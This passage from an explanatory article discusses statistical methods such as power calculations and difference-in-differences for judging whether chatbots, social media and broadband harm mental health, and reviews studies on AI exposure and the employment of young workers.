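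An effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of passing the usual 5% significance test. The smallest sudden rise that the design can reliably detect is therefore about 104 deaths a month, or 2.5%. Comparing the two averages without fitting trends would halve this limit, but it would count any background trend as an effect of the event.

Smaller groups have higher limits. For ages 10 to 17, with around 130 suicides a month, the same calculation gives a limit of about 14%.

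A gradual rise is harder to detect. With the same 48 months of data, researchers can detect a change in slope only if deaths rise by about 7.5 more each month than they did before, which adds up to 180 extra deaths a month, or 4.4%, by the end of the second year. In *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, Linden (2025) likewise found that changes in trend generally have to be larger than changes in level to be detected, and larger still when the series is short or strongly autocorrelated.

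If chatbot use grew in a straight line from nothing in late 2022 to half of adults in early 2026, about 30% of adults would have been using them after two years. For the national total to be 4.4% higher by then, the average user's risk would have to be about 15% higher.

Real figures are also noisier than this. Among Americans aged 30 to 64, who accounted for about 2,200 suicides a month, Bridge and colleagues' interval for a jump in April 2017 ran from a 5% fall to a 12% rise. Chance alone would have produced an interval about a third as wide. Seasonal adjustment explains some of the extra width, and real swings in the suicide rate probably explain much of the rest. If the national total is as noisy, a sudden rise would have to be between 7% and 8%, or about 310 deaths a month, for this design to detect it reliably. A gradual rise would have to reach about 13% after two years, which would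 mean chatbots had raised the average user's risk by more than 40%.

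## What can a comparison of exposed and unexposed groups show?

A control series can correct a before-and-after comparison for other events that happened at the same time. Researchers using *difference-in-differences* make this correction by measuring how much a harm changed in a group that received the product, then subtracting the change over the same period in a group that did not.

Suppose a chatbot launches in one region but not in its neighbour. Researchers survey teenagers in both regions for depression just before the launch and again two years later.

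| | Before | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the chatbot | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Region without it | 18% | 21% | +3 points |
| Gap between them | 2 points | 5 points | +3 points |

Depression in the exposed region rose from 20% to 26%. It also rose by 3 points where nobody had the chatbot, so the exposed region would probably have reached 23% without it. The difference-in-differences estimate of the chatbot's effect is therefore 3 points, rather than the 6 you would get by looking only at the exposed region.

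Lasting differences between the regions, such as wealth, cancel out because they affect the figures both before and after the launch. So do events that raise both rates equally, such as a recession or a new diagnostic manual. A confounder that changes in only one region still biases the comparison.

### The parallel trends assumption

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the product, which economists call *parallel trends*. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the exposed region without the chatbot. Suppose depression there was already rising one point a year faster than in the neighbouring region. Over two years it would have risen 2 points more even without the chatbot, so 2 of the 3 points are bias and the chatbot's effect is 1 point.

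Researchers usually look for such a difference in earlier data, and they take a steady gap between the groups before the launch as support for the assumption. The economist Jonathan Roth has shown that this support is often weak, because a small study can easily miss a difference in trends large enough to matter. Suppose the regions drifted apart by 2 points in the two years before the launch, and the surveys measure that drift with a standard error of 1.5 points. The drift would be statistically significant only about one time in four. The other three times, researchers would report no sign of diverging trends and publish an estimate that was mostly bias.

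Passing the test can make the bias worse. If the two groups were already diverging, a study is more likely to pass when the last survey before the launch happened to make the gap between them look too small. The same error makes the rise after the launch look too large.

Roth and Ashesh Rambachan proposed a better use of the earlier data: calculating how far the trends would have to diverge before the conclusion failed. Suppose the gap between the regions never moved by more than half a point a year before the launch. If it would have moved no faster afterwards without the chatbot, the drift over two years would be at most 1 point in either direction, and the chatbot's effect would lie between 2 and 4 points. If the gap could have moved twice as fast, the effect would lie between 1 and 5 points. The conclusion that the chatbot did harm fails only if the gap could have moved at least three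 times as fast as its fastest rate before the launch.

Another version, for groups whose trends already differed, extends the difference in a straight line and then lets the line bend. When the exposed region was already gaining one point a year relative to the unexposed one, a straight line gives an effect of 1 point. If that yearly gain could change by up to half a point each year, the effect could be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5 points, and researchers could no longer say that the chatbot did harm. Ranges from real data are wider because they have to include sampling error. Researchers also have to decide how much divergence is plausible, and the earlier data can't settle that if something unprecedented happened at the time of the launch.

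The answer also depends on whether researchers work in points or proportions. Depression rose by 3 points in the unexposed region, which is a sixth of its starting level. If the exposed region would also have risen by a sixth, it would have reached 23.3%, and the effect is 2.7 points instead of 3. That hardly matters here because the regions started close together. If the exposed region had started at 36%, the two assumptions would predict 39% and 42%. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, argues for this reason that the method is most credible when the groups start at similar levels. (Dean Eckles has worked for Facebook and Twitter, and discloses this.)

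### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's early rollout created a natural experiment, a situation in which an outside event determines who is exposed. Many people wanted to use the site before they were allowed to. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other colleges over the next two and a half years, and admitted the general public in September 2006. To join, a student needed an email address from a college on the company's list. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges had about 86 accounts for every 100 undergraduates.

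Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used Facebook's college-by-college launch to estimate its effect on students' mental health. They found launch dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which used to list the newest ones. They matched these dates with more than 430,000 responses, from 2000 to 2008, to the National College Health Assessment, a twice-yearly survey. They then combined students' answers about symptoms such as hopelessness, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and about treatment for depression, into a single index of poor mental health.

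The survey didn't record who had a Facebook account, so the study estimates the effect of Facebook's arrival on everyone at a college, including students who never joined. This estimate suits the historical trends question because it includes any harm to students without accounts. To protect colleges' privacy, the survey's owners released only the semester when Facebook launched at each college, so the colleges fall into four groups: spring 2004, autumn 2004, spring 2005 and autumn 2005.

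#### The problem with staggered launches

When a product reaches colleges on different dates, economists have usually run a single regression with a term for each college, a term for each survey date and an indicator of whether the college had the product yet. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that this regression averages every two-group comparison, including some in which the "unexposed" group already has the product. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong if the product's effect grows over time.

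Suppose depression would have stayed at 20% at two colleges without the product, and the product adds 1 percentage point in its first year and 3 by its second.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| College A, product arrives in year 1 | 20% | 21% | 23% |
| College B, product arrives in year 2 | 20% | 20% | 21% |

Between years 0 and 1, depression rises by 1 point at A and stays the same at B, which gives the correct estimate of a 1-point effect. Between years 1 and 2, B gets the product and depression rises by 1 point at B, but it rises by 2 points at A because the product's effect there is still growing. With A as the control, the product seems to have reduced depression at B by 1 point. The standard regression averages the two comparisons and gives an estimated effect of zero, although the product harmed students at both colleges.

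Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, and several other teams, have developed methods that compare each group only with groups still waiting for the product. In the example, these methods give the correct estimate for year 1 but none for year 2, when no college is still waiting. For the same reason, Braghieri and colleagues could use them to follow the effect for only two semesters after a launch. They found that the harm grew over those semesters, whereas the standard regression had shown a fairly flat effect.

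#### The size of the effect

Braghieri and colleagues' preferred estimate, from the standard regression, is that Facebook's arrival worsened the mental health index by 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.033, 95% interval about 0.02 to 0.15). They describe this as about 22% of the effect of losing a job, or as equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. Allowing each group of colleges its own straight-line trend reduces the estimate only slightly, to 0.077. The effect was larger among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits predicted a higher risk of mental illness.

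The rise could in principle have come from greater openness about mental illness, like some of the rises in recorded harm described earlier, but Braghieri and colleagues found little sign of this. Students were no less likely to skip the mental health questions after Facebook arrived. They also did not report more sexual assault or illegal drug use, though a general loosening of stigma should have made them more willing to do so.

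Comparing students within the same college avoids the assumption that different colleges share a trend. In early 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had spent one full semester with Facebook, while a final-year student had spent more than three. Among students at the same college who answered the same survey, those with longer exposure reported worse mental health. This comparison assumes instead that the gap between older and younger students would have stayed the same without Facebook. Its agreement with the comparison across colleges is reassuring because the two have different weaknesses.

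#### Facebook's share of the rise in depression

The share of students reporting severe depression in the past year rose by about 12.2 percentage points between 2000 and 2019. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook's arrival added 2.96 points, or 24% of the rise. They describe the assumptions behind this as strong: that students' use of Facebook did not change much after 2004–05, and that its effects stayed the same and did not accumulate.

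The 24% is also imprecise. If the estimate for severe depression is as uncertain as the one for the whole index, the share could be anywhere from about 6% to 42%.

If the assumptions are right, Facebook had made its whole contribution by about 2006, when nearly every college had it, and explains none of the increase since then. But much of the increase came later, with the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode rising by 83% between 2008 and 2018. If the effects did accumulate, as the study's results suggest, 24% may be too low, but data that end in 2008 can't show by how much.

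Facebook in 2004 was also very different from later social media, with profiles and friend lists but no feed of posts. Braghieri and colleagues argue that their findings remain relevant because the most likely cause of the harm was students comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers, which later platforms also encourage. They found larger effects among students who lived off campus or had credit card debt, who might feel that others were doing better. After Facebook arrived, students also came to believe that others drank more, although reports of their own drinking changed much less.

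#### Harvard and the community colleges

Eckles objects that the colleges at either end of the rollout were too different. The spring 2004 group included universities such as Harvard and Duke, while the autumn 2005 group included many community colleges. These two groups matter most because they provide the longest period in which some colleges clearly had Facebook and others clearly did not. Students in the spring 2004 group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as Facebook's estimated effect. Eckles thinks the mental health of students with such different starting risks may not have changed in parallel even without Facebook, especially as those at elite universities were probably taking up other internet services faster.

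The estimate is statistically significant only if both of these groups are in the data. Without the spring 2004 colleges, it falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040. Braghieri and colleagues replied that this estimate may be too low, because those colleges had Facebook the longest and had more students at high risk, who seemed to suffer larger effects. Eckles answered that this higher starting risk makes parallel trends doubtful.

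Both sides accept that the fall from 0.085 to 0.059 doesn't show that the full estimate is wrong, because chance could easily produce a fall that small. The data from before the launches show no divergence between the groups, but Eckles points out that the margins of error are wide enough to hide a good deal of divergence. Rambachan and Roth's bounds would show how much divergence there could be before the result no longer held. Facebook probably did harm students' mental health, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the headline estimate suggests.

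### The spread of broadband

Broadband reached some places years before others, often for technical reasons unrelated to young people's mental health. In Italy, a town could get early broadband only if it had a fibre link to a major telephone exchange, and phone companies had chosen the sites of those exchanges long before anyone needed fast internet. In *Lost in the Net*, Donati, Durante and colleagues compared towns at different distances from these exchanges, using all mental disorders that Italian hospitals diagnosed between 2001 and 2013. Access to broadband increased diagnoses among young people but not among older ones.

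Golin (2022), in *The effect of broadband Internet on the gender gap in mental health*, similarly combined features of the German telephone network with a survey that records where respondents live. Broadband worsened women's mental health, mainly among those aged 17 to 30, and had no such effect on men.

*High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022) examined Spanish hospital records from 2007 to 2019, the years when smartphones and Instagram spread. Fibre spread unevenly between provinces, partly because the main phone company, Telefónica, had a stronger presence in some than in others. By 2019 Málaga had 156 installed lines per 100 inhabitants and Lugo had 62. An increase of one standard deviation in fibre use raised mental health diagnoses at ages 15 to 19 by 13.3%, and girls accounted for all of the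 rise. Cases of self-harm and attempted suicide among girls of that age more than doubled. The researchers found no significant effect at ages 20 to 24.

Some of the extra diagnoses in Spain could be due to people becoming more willing to seek help, since people also learn about mental illness online. However, Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues also found some evidence that suicides among teenagers rose.

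*Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S.* (Churchill and Johnson, 2026) used school surveys from 2009 to 2019. It found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a state's broadband access was associated with a 9.3% to 16.5% rise in suicidal thoughts among adolescents, with the clearest effects among girls. The figures come from survey answers, so hospital coding can't have inflated them.

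Adults may be affected too. In *The Effect of Broadband Internet on Mental Health-Related Disability Insurance Claims*, Fernández Guerrico and Tojerow estimate that broadband internet increased such claims in Belgium by 31%. The absolute increase was small, at 0.054 percentage points.

#### A contrary result

Johnson and Persico (2024) found in *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing* that early broadband in the United States reduced suicides. Between 2000 and 2008, a 10% increase in the share of a county's residents with access led to about 1% fewer suicides. The fall was concentrated among people aged 25 to 64. Poverty and unemployment also fell as broadband arrived, and the researchers think better job prospects explain most of the effect.

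Johnson and Persico calculate that the fall in unemployment would have reduced suicides by about 0.3% at most, so the economic explanation accounts for less than a third of the estimated effect. Their data also show suicides falling in the year before broadband's recorded arrival, which would normally be a warning that the groups may not have been on parallel trends. They attribute this early fall to their records, which note access only once a year, in June, so some places had broadband for months before it was counted. That is plausible, but it is hard to distinguish from a decline that began before broadband arrived. The records also measured access crudely, counting a whole zip code as connected if it had one customer.

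Even if the result is right, it doesn't contradict the other American study, which Kathryn Johnson also co-wrote. Johnson and Persico studied deaths, mostly of working-age adults, before smartphones were common, while Churchill and Johnson studied suicidal thoughts among teenagers in the following decade. Broadband could have helped adults find work in 2003 and harmed teenage girls in 2015. For 2009 to 2018, Johnson and Persico's estimates change direction, and more broadband was associated with more suicides, though most of these estimates are not statistically significant.

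### Can broadband's effect be credited to social media?

Haidt and Rausch include natural experiments among their seven lines of evidence that social media harms adolescents. The broadband studies are weaker evidence of this than the Facebook study, because a fast connection also brings other things into the home, such as streaming, games, pornography, shopping and online work.

In Spain, Instagram spread from 2012, Netflix and HBO from 2015 and TikTok from 2017, all while fibre was being installed. Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues found that fast internet increased addictive use and reduced the time girls spent on sleep, homework, family and friends. Either social media or streaming could explain these findings. A girl who lost sleep after her family got fibre might have been scrolling through Instagram or watching a drama series.

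The larger effects on girls fit social media better than games, since girls tend to use social media more and boys tend to play more games. Churchill and Johnson also found that broadband was associated with more cyberbullying and body dissatisfaction among girls, which social media could plausibly cause. But the Spanish researchers found no effect on online bullying, so the findings conflict on how the harm happens. The Italian data start in 2001, before Facebook existed, so social media can't explain any effect in the earliest years.

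In a more direct test of social media, Johnson and Persico used the same launch dates as Braghieri and colleagues and found that Facebook's arrival at colleges had no detectable effect on suicides, either at ages 18 to 22 or in the whole population. But suicide is rare at those ages, and they note that Facebook could have worsened mental health without causing a measurable number of deaths.

The broadband studies could also understate social media's effect. Teenagers without fibre at home could still use Instagram on a phone, so the "unexposed" provinces were partly exposed. The method also removes every change that affected all places equally, so it can't show how much of a national rise came from the internet. To estimate that, a researcher has to assume that differences between well-connected and poorly connected places also apply to the whole country over time.

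### Why chatbots are harder to study

The Facebook study worked because some colleges got the site later than others, so it could compare colleges with access to those still without it. OpenAI, however, released ChatGPT to most of the world on the same day. If a product raises depression scores by 3 points in every region at once, subtracting one region's change from another's gives an estimated effect of zero.

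Researchers can still compare places or groups that took up chatbots quickly with slower ones. This needs a stronger assumption than parallel trends, as Johnson and Persico explain about broadband, which most American counties already had to some degree. Places with less of the product must have responded to it much as places with more would have responded to the same amount. That is doubtful for chatbots, because people choose how much to use them. The heaviest users may be those who benefit most, or those who have nobody else to talk to. Regions with heavy use are also likely to have younger populations, whose mental health may have changed differently since the pandemic.

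Comparing individual users with non-users can make a chatbot look harmful even if it has no effect. Suppose a study starts with 500 users and 500 non-users, with 50 depressed people in each group. Nobody's health changes during the year, but 20 of the depressed non-users start confiding in a chatbot. There are now 70 depressed people among 520 users (13.5%) and 30 among 480 non-users (6.3%). Researchers using difference-in-differences would conclude that chatbots raised depression by about 7 percentage points. They can avoid this by keeping people in the group they started in, but then the "non-user" group includes more and more users as the study goes on.

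Chatbots can also affect people who don't use them. If the chatbot in the first example made depression 1 point more common in the neighbouring region too, perhaps because people there lost touch with friends who preferred the chatbot, its true effect in the exposed region would be 4 points, but the comparison would still give 3. This was mostly not a problem for early Facebook, because students could connect only with others at their own college. The problem is worse for employment, where AI can affect graduates who don't use it by leading companies to stop hiring them.

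Some differences in access do exist. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to it, while the rest of Europe kept access. A block that short could change what people write online but probably not how many become ill, and Italians could get around it with software that hid their location.

OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia at launch. But both countries have developed chatbots of their own. Russia had been at war since February 2022, so it would be unreasonable to assume that its suicide rate and Italy's would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT.

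Launches inside a platform are more promising. A company may add a chatbot to one part of its service, or offer it to some users before others, and its logs record exactly when each person's access began.

### A Chinese counselling platform

Zhang, Zheng and Yan (2026), in *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities*, studied a launch of this kind on a Chinese platform with 43 million registered patients and about 42,000 counsellors. Patients can post their problems in free public forums, where counsellors can answer them, or pay for private sessions. In February 2023 the platform added an AI agent that replied to posts in one of its two main forums, Thoughts, but not in the other, Answers.

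To study how counsellors reacted to the arrival of AI on their platform, Zhang and colleagues compared 492 of them with 492 similar counsellors on a rival platform that had no AI. They also compared counsellors' activity in 2023 with their own activity in the same weeks of 2022. In both comparisons, counsellors posted more in Thoughts after the AI arrived. The estimated increase was about four times as large in the comparison with 2022 as in the comparison with the rival platform, where it was only marginally significant. Counsellors' replies stayed about the same length but received fewer likes each.

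Patients' posts in Thoughts roughly doubled after the launch, while their posts in Answers fell by about 64%. Measured from the baseline in the researchers' regressions, those changes are roughly 420 more posts a week in Thoughts and 440 fewer in Answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI expanded patients' engagement and that some of the activity moved from Answers, but on these figures nearly all of the increase in Thoughts may have come from there.

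The platform also shows why the choice of control group matters. Answers had the same patients as Thoughts and no AI. If researchers had used it as the unexposed group, they would have added its losses to the gains in Thoughts, and the AI would have appeared to multiply posts almost sixfold. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by comparing against another platform and an earlier year.

The estimates of patients' posts rely on a comparison with the earlier year, which has a different problem. Shanghai was in lockdown in the spring of 2022, and China abandoned its strict Covid controls that December, about ten weeks before the AI arrived. Patients may have posted differently in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI.

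All of these results measure activity, not whether patients got better or worse. The figures on private sessions are the closest to patients' care. After the launch, counsellors who did not post in the public forums gained fewer new paying patients than before, while those who posted gained more. Some patients may have talked to the AI instead of paying for a counsellor, which could have harmed them. The AI could also have helped people who would never have paid for one. Counts of posts and sessions don't show which happened.

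## Has AI reduced jobs for young workers?

ChatGPT reached most places at once, but a chatbot can do far more of a junior accountant's work than a roofer's. Economists therefore compare occupations to see whether employment has fallen behind in those where AI can do most of the work. Group comparisons have tested AI's role in this harm more directly than in any other harm to a whole population, though researchers still disagree about the size of the effect and its cause.

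### How researchers score an occupation

In this research, exposure is measured for occupations rather than individual workers. Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published a widely used set of scores in 2024. For each task listed in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without making the result worse. A task counts fully if the model could do this by itself, and half if it would need other software built around it. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which 8 count fully and 4 count half, scores (8 + 2)/20 = 0.5. Researchers usually rank occupations by score and divide them into five groups. Software developers are in the most exposed group, and cleaners are in the least exposed.

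Such scores measure what AI could do, which may differ from what employers use it for. The Anthropic Economic Index instead counts the tasks people give Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It also separates *automative* use, in which the AI does the task, from *augmentative* use, in which it helps a person do it. But it covers only Anthropic's customers.

### The payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. The study first appeared in August 2025. The August 2026 version follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

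The records show no mass job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had grown at the same rate as the others, every 100 would have become 110. They became 89, which is 19% fewer. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

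The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because more young workers left. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

The 19% compares young workers' employment in exposed occupations with their employment in less exposed ones, so it can be large even if the total number of young people with jobs stays the same. Suppose 1,000 young people work, 570 of them in exposed occupations, which is close to the real share. AI then leads firms to fill 50 fewer exposed jobs, and the 50 people who would have held them find less exposed work instead. Exposed employment falls by 9% to 520, and other employment rises by 12% to 480. The shortfall on the same measure is 18%, although 1,000 young people still have jobs. In the real data, total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%, but every older age group grew, by as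 much as 11%.

The way people use AI gives some evidence about the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered automative use, where people hand a task over to AI, together with augmentative use, where AI helps them do it. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automative use had lost about 10% more of its 22- to 25-year-olds, while augmentative use made no clear difference at that age. The link with automation was much weaker at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for older workers. This is what we would expect if AI were replacing junior staff, but the tasks people hand over entirely to a chatbot are often routine ones that employers could also standardise or send abroad.

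Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI also fell most in the states where people use Claude most, by about 19%. Those states may also have had the largest technology industries and the most remote work, so the pattern is only weak evidence that AI was the cause.

### Comparing jobs inside the same firm

A firm that loses money may stop hiring in every department. To remove the effect of such shocks, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared more and less exposed jobs within each firm. Suppose a hospital employs 100 young people in billing, which is more exposed to AI, and 100 on its wards, then loses some of its funding. A year later, it has 80 in billing and 90 on the wards. The loss of funding can explain a fall common to both, but billing has fallen 11% relative to the wards (80/90 = 0.89). The regression makes this comparison across all the firms at once, with a separate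 allowance for each firm in each month. It can't remove the effect of a shock to one occupation, such as a decision to move billing abroad.

For ages 22 to 25, the within-firm estimates also point to declines in the two most exposed groups, but some are imprecise. They also changed more than the simple comparison did when the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations. The 2025 versions of the study led with within-firm estimates of 13% and then 16%, whereas the 2026 version leads with the simple comparison's 19%. Because these three figures come from two different measures, they can't be read as a steady decline. On the simple comparison alone, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

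### Testing the rival explanations

Occupations with high exposure scores also tend to need degrees, pay well and allow people to work from home, so anything else that has hurt such jobs since 2022 could be a confounder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several possible confounders by comparing occupations with similar levels of the trait in question. For firms with records since 2018, the table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen behind that in the least exposed fifth by June 2026.

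| Trait held constant | Gap, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work in job adverts | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, so adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged. The sensitivity scores are based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office jobs. Timing is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates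 had stabilised and begun to fall.

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. In 2022, a change in US tax law also stopped firms from immediately deducting the cost of research, including software development, which made programmers more expensive to employ. Both explanations mainly concern technology jobs, so if they explained most of the gap, leaving those jobs out should shrink it substantially. The estimated gap barely changed without computer occupations and was only slightly smaller without technology firms, so neither explanation can account for most of it.

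Remote work could hurt young workers if managers are reluctant to train staff they rarely meet, and jobs that people can do from home are easier to move abroad. Yet occupations more exposed to AI also did worse among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. However, the economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method as closely as possible to payroll data, the link remained. The two teams used different data and different definitions of a junior worker, and nobody has yet shown which are better.

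The result weakens most after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees, which halves the gap and leaves an interval that includes zero. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' skills, or demand for them fell for some other reason, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is hurting graduates' jobs because it is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. Researchers can't tell from the data which is right. Among occupations where most workers have degrees, employment of young workers differed little between the more and less exposed. Among occupations where few do, the most exposed lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, so education can't be the whole explanation.

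#### Declines that began before ChatGPT

The comparison also requires the two groups of occupations to have had parallel trends, and they did not. Early in the pandemic, exposed jobs gained on the least exposed, by about 13 points by mid-2020. They then lost ground, and by November 2022 they were back to roughly their 2018–19 position relative to the least exposed. They have since fallen about 17 points below it.

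Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a temporary boom would have returned exposed jobs to their old position and left them there. That isn't quite right, because a firm that hired too many graduates in 2021 might hire unusually few for several years afterwards. But hiring at such a firm should have begun to recover by 2026, and the gap was still growing. The end of the boom probably explains the fall before ChatGPT better than the fall since.

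A general slowdown in hiring is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes the argument that a slowdown could reduce the number of young workers without employers targeting them. Suppose a firm hires 25 accountants aged 22 each year, so it has 100 aged 22 to 25. If it cuts all hiring by a fifth, it will have only 80 in that age group four years later, when everyone in the original group will be over 25. The number of staff in their forties will hardly change, because most of them joined years ago. The fall in young workers would be larger in jobs exposed to AI because those jobs more often require degrees, so more of their workers start at 22 or later.

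Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require degrees and among workers aged 18 to 21. This weakens the argument, although the younger group is small and its numbers are volatile. The slowdown could still explain part of the gap in graduate jobs.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

Some researchers use an earlier trend, rather than a comparison group, as the counterfactual. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, extends the 2005–2019 trend in American white-collar employment to the present. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, there would be about 33.4 million jobs on that trend, but there are only about 31.9 million. The two groups attribute the 1.5 million "missing" jobs to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs.

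*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes RAISE US as a non-profit that promotes retraining and whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The report's subtitle describes AI as narrowing the first rung of office careers. A trend line can't establish that AI is the cause, and the report's researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may also have contributed.

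The estimated shortfall depends heavily on which years are used to calculate the trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, uses 2015 to 2019. He finds that employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year in that period, and that by early 2026 it was about 3 million below what continued growth at that rate would have produced. The longer period, 2005 to 2019, includes the recession of 2008–09, so its average growth was probably slower. Levanon's 8% shortfall also implies about 34.5 million actual jobs, not 31.9 million, so the two estimates cover slightly different jobs.

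The result is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. His figures imply about 33.4 million jobs at the end of 2019. Growth of 1.9% a year would have raised that to 37.5 million by February 2026, 3 million more than the actual number. At 1.2%, the total would have been 35.9 million and the gap only 1.4 million. At 0.5%, no jobs would be missing. Each tenth of a percentage point in the assumed rate changes the gap by more than 200,000 jobs.

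Another choice is to start from the peak. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that these sectors gained an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and then lost 19,000 a month. If the earlier gains had continued, these sectors would have had almost 2.5 million more jobs after three years. But that decade ended with the pandemic hiring boom, so its average may be too high a baseline.

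The choice of trend also affects whether there was any over-hiring to correct. Levanon argues that there wasn't, because employment in late 2022 had only just returned to his trend. With a trend that grows by 1.2% a year, employment would by then have been about 700,000 above trend, and some of the later decline would be a correction.

Levanon also argues that temporary causes would have produced a shrinking gap, whereas this one is widening. But the gap would also widen if the projected trend were too steep. If office employment was going to grow more slowly in the 2020s for any reason, including an ageing population, it would fall further below the old trend every year. White-collar employment also peaked five months after ChatGPT's release, which is early for AI to be the cause because few firms had reorganised their work around it by then.

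The report's evidence on entry-level jobs has a similar problem. In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, a period that includes the hiring boom. However, the boom is a less likely explanation for the decline because the share was almost unchanged in the economy as a whole.

### How far do the studies agree?

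Several studies have found little or no effect of AI on employment, but they often measure something different. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) tracks the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) links surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to government records of earnings and hours. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly American household survey, to measure how far young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen behind their employment in other jobs. It then subtracts the same gap for older workers.

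| Study | Country and latest data | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US, June 2026 | Jobs held by people aged 22–25 | 19% shortfall in exposed occupations |
| *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* | US, September 2026 | Young people's jobs, relative to older workers' | Shortfall of about an eighth in exposed occupations |
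| Yale Budget Lab | US, July 2025 | Employment and unemployment at all ages | No link with AI exposure |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, two years after ChatGPT's launch | Earnings and hours | No effect larger than 2% |

The Yale result and the payroll result are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall among those workers amounts to about 0.6% of all jobs, too little to noticeably change the mix of occupations. A later round of the Yale tracking still found no connection between AI use and employment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

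Like the payroll study, the household survey shows weak employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI. The number of young people in these jobs fell in the payroll data, but in the survey it hardly changed, although it was expected to grow.

A larger government survey, the American Community Survey, raises more doubt about the size of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with their payroll data for 2022 to 2024. Among the youngest workers, the most exposed occupations fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in the survey, a gap small enough to be chance.

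Both sources show exposed jobs falling behind by similar amounts in professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points). In education, health and public administration, the payroll data show them falling behind by 7.4 points, while the survey shows them pulling ahead by 24.5. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers explain some of this difference, but the overall gap in the unweighted survey is still only 4.7 points. Young people probably lost ground in private office work, but the 19% figure overstates the shortfall across the whole economy.

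The evidence on pay conflicts too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found no effect on employment but slower real wage growth in the most exposed occupations, mainly among the lowest paid. The base salary figures leave out bonuses, overtime and tips, which might partly explain the conflicting results.

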